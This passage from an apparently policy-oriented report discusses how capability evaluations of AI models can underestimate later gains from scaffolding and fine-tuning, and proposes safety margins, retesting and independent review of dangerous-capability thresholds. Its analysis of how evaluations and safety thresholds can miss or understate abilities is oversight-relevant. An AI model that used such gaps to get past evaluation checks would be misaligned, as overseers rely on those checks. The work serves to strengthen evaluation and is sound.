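Better scaffolds can't close this gap, because the index gives each model one value regardless of how the paper tested it. Suppose a paper published in 2026 tests a model from 2024 with a plain prompt and reports a score of 20%. With tools and a good scaffold, the same model might score 35%, while a 2026 model might score 60% with the plain prompt. The 2024 model's elicitation gap is 15 points. The 40-point difference between the two models' plain-prompt scores comes from testing an old model, and only a new test with a newer model would reveal it.

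*Frontier Lag* separately counts papers that tested a lower-tier model when a stronger one from the same family was available and papers that left out important settings. Of 524 full papers on models that can reason at length, only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. Of the papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to tools. In most cases, then, a reader can't tell whether a weak set-up contributed to a low score.

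An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many of those conclusions would change with a current model. They also cite METR as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version. METR's experiment with GPT-4 doesn't support that as a general rule, because even OpenAI's post-training mattered only about as much as a change of model.

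### How much better elicitation could still get

In 2025, AI safety researchers disagreed about how much unused ability existing models had, which some of them call an overhang. Those who think it is large point to GPT-3, because when OpenAI released it, nobody knew most of the things that people would later get it to do. Companies have since moved on to each new model before anyone has studied the last one thoroughly. On this view, years of further work on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning will get far more out of today's models than any tester can now. The missing abilities may exist even though nobody can name them yet, as was the case with GPT-3. If so, a safety rule that takes effect when a test first detects a dangerous ability might come too late.

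The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has already made many of the easy gains. Developers now train models for long periods to reason, use tools and finish tasks, at least on tasks whose results a computer can check. Many of the remaining failures look like poor reasoning, for instance about unfamiliar code, and a better prompt won't fix that. Spending much more on inference might give the results of a model from six to twelve months later, but few would pay for it. And when a person writes a long, detailed prompt for one task, part of the improvement comes from that person's own thinking.

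People on this side also cite METR's GPT-4 experiment, in which improving the scaffold brought only a small and statistically uncertain gain. METR was more cautious, finding tentative evidence that dramatic gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, but still expecting "substantial headroom to remain". It also thought dangerous abilities might have more room for improvement than the abilities it tested, because OpenAI had probably done less to optimise the dangerous ones.

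The two sides came closest to agreeing on long, messy tasks such as running a small shop, where success is hard to check and developers have put in less work. One suggestion is to assume a model could do these tasks as well as comparable tasks that are easy to check. This gives a cautious estimate of the gap, but someone has to decide which tasks are comparable.

The results from 2026 suggest that how much a launch-time score tells a reader depends on the kind of task. On software repairs, which developers have worked on intensively, Liu and Han found little difference between a minimal scaffold and a polished product. On unfamiliar games and on LawBench, changes to the harness raised scores greatly, although the LawBench result comes from a small open model. All these gains appeared within weeks or months, so they don't show whether a model's score will keep rising for years.

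A better test would use an open-weight model, so that everyone could be sure the weights had not changed. An independent tester would hold two hidden sets of tasks, one resembling the tasks that developers train on and the other made up of long, messy work. Every year, several teams would build the best scaffold they could for a fixed cost per task, and the tester would publish every result, including failures. Scores that kept climbing for three or four years would mean the overhang was large, while scores that levelled off after a few months would mean reinforcement learning had captured most of it. Running each task dozens of times would also show whether the gains came from succeeding more often on tasks the model could already sometimes solve or from solving new ones.

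The same teams could try to bring a model from 18 months ago up to the level of a current one. If they succeeded at a reasonable cost, a launch-time score would be a poor guide to what the model could do later. METR proposes a similar but smaller test, in which another team tries to beat the original testers' result and the testers later compare their forecast with what agents have achieved.

### Safety margins

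A developer that has to decide today whether a model is safe to release can't wait for such a study. It can instead add a safety margin for the improvements it expects before the next test. METR's protocol shows how this could work with a single score. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from one to four minutes at level 0 up to 64 to 256 hours at level 6, so the time limits rise fourfold from each level to the next. The tester averages the success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get L, and converts the sum into hours:

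H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's examples has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0%. The sum is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. (This is a different measure from the time horizon at a 50% success rate, though the idea is similar.)

Suppose a developer expects six months of scaffold work to add 0.5 to L, which doubles the horizon. It should then treat the model as if it had scored 3.4 hours. If its rules require stronger security at three hours or more, the developer must put that security in place now, even though the measured score is well below three hours. The adjustment can also include the effect of further training, or of fine-tuning by outsiders if the developer plans to publish the weights.

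METR explains how to use the adjustment but gives no figure for it, pointing instead to its GPT-4 experiment for a rough idea of the size. It does say that a model with a horizon below one hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale, and it calls this threshold very conservative.

Davidson and colleagues propose creating a safety buffer by lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of passed tasks at which the model counts as dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. The company's current rules may differ.

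A low pass mark is useful for catching rare successes because it counts an ability before anyone has made it reliable, but it requires many attempts. If a model's true success rate on a task is exactly 10%, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see fewer than two successes, and so record a fail, about 39% of the time. A low pass mark also doesn't help when a new harness lets a model do something it could never do before. On the *Blow Out* question, the model failed every time with the old harness and nearly always succeeded with the new one, so no pass mark above zero would have given a warning. Lowering the number of tasks a model has to pass helps more with this problem.

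| Source | Effort before the score counts | Allowance for later gains | Checks afterwards | Size of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | Moderate: remove spurious failures and work on the main causes of the rest | Testers declare that the margin is sufficient | Ideally, another team tries to do better, and testers compare forecasts with later results | No figure |
| METR's protocol | Enough that another team could not improve the score quickly and predictably | Adjust the score for expected elicitation or training | A new calculation before each major step, such as deployment or further scaling | No figure |
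| Davidson and colleagues | The best enhancements available | Lower the pass mark or the number of tasks to pass | Developers monitor how customers use the model | No figure of their own |

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer that monitors a closed model's inputs and outputs can notice a risky enhancement and restrict access or switch off features. It therefore needs a smaller safety margin at release. A developer that publishes the weights can't respond this way, so it needs the full margin from the start.

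None of these proposals sets a date for retesting a released model, yet most of the public re-scorings described earlier came within a few months of launch, and some within days. A company's safety policy is easier to judge if it covers the same points as the table: how much effort testers must make, how large the margin is, and what triggers a new test after release. Outsiders cannot check a promise to allow for "future elicitation" if it gives neither a number nor a date.

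### If every model crosses the threshold

A margin big enough to cover the largest gains in this report would put nearly every capable model above the danger threshold. Developers would then have to pay for protections that most models don't need, and the threshold would no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones.

In reply, METR recommends setting the threshold for a first, rough test very conservatively. If a model crosses it, METR recommends pausing to develop more thorough tests aimed at the specific danger before doing anything more expensive. A false alarm then leads to a delay and some further testing. METR designed its own protocol to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars, which is modest compared with the cost of training a leading model.

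METR also points out that a developer would be designing the new tests just after crossing its own threshold, when it is under intense pressure to continue. It could choose tests that give the result it wants. METR therefore wants independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine any new tests and their results.

The reply also works only if closer tests can clear some models. That was plausible in 2024, when a one-hour horizon was a useful dividing line. By July 2026, AISI estimated a horizon of about 14 hours for the most capable models on cybersecurity tasks. The two measures differ, but a model that strong would probably cross a one-hour threshold even with no margin, so the size of the margin matters less than whether the developer's safeguards work.
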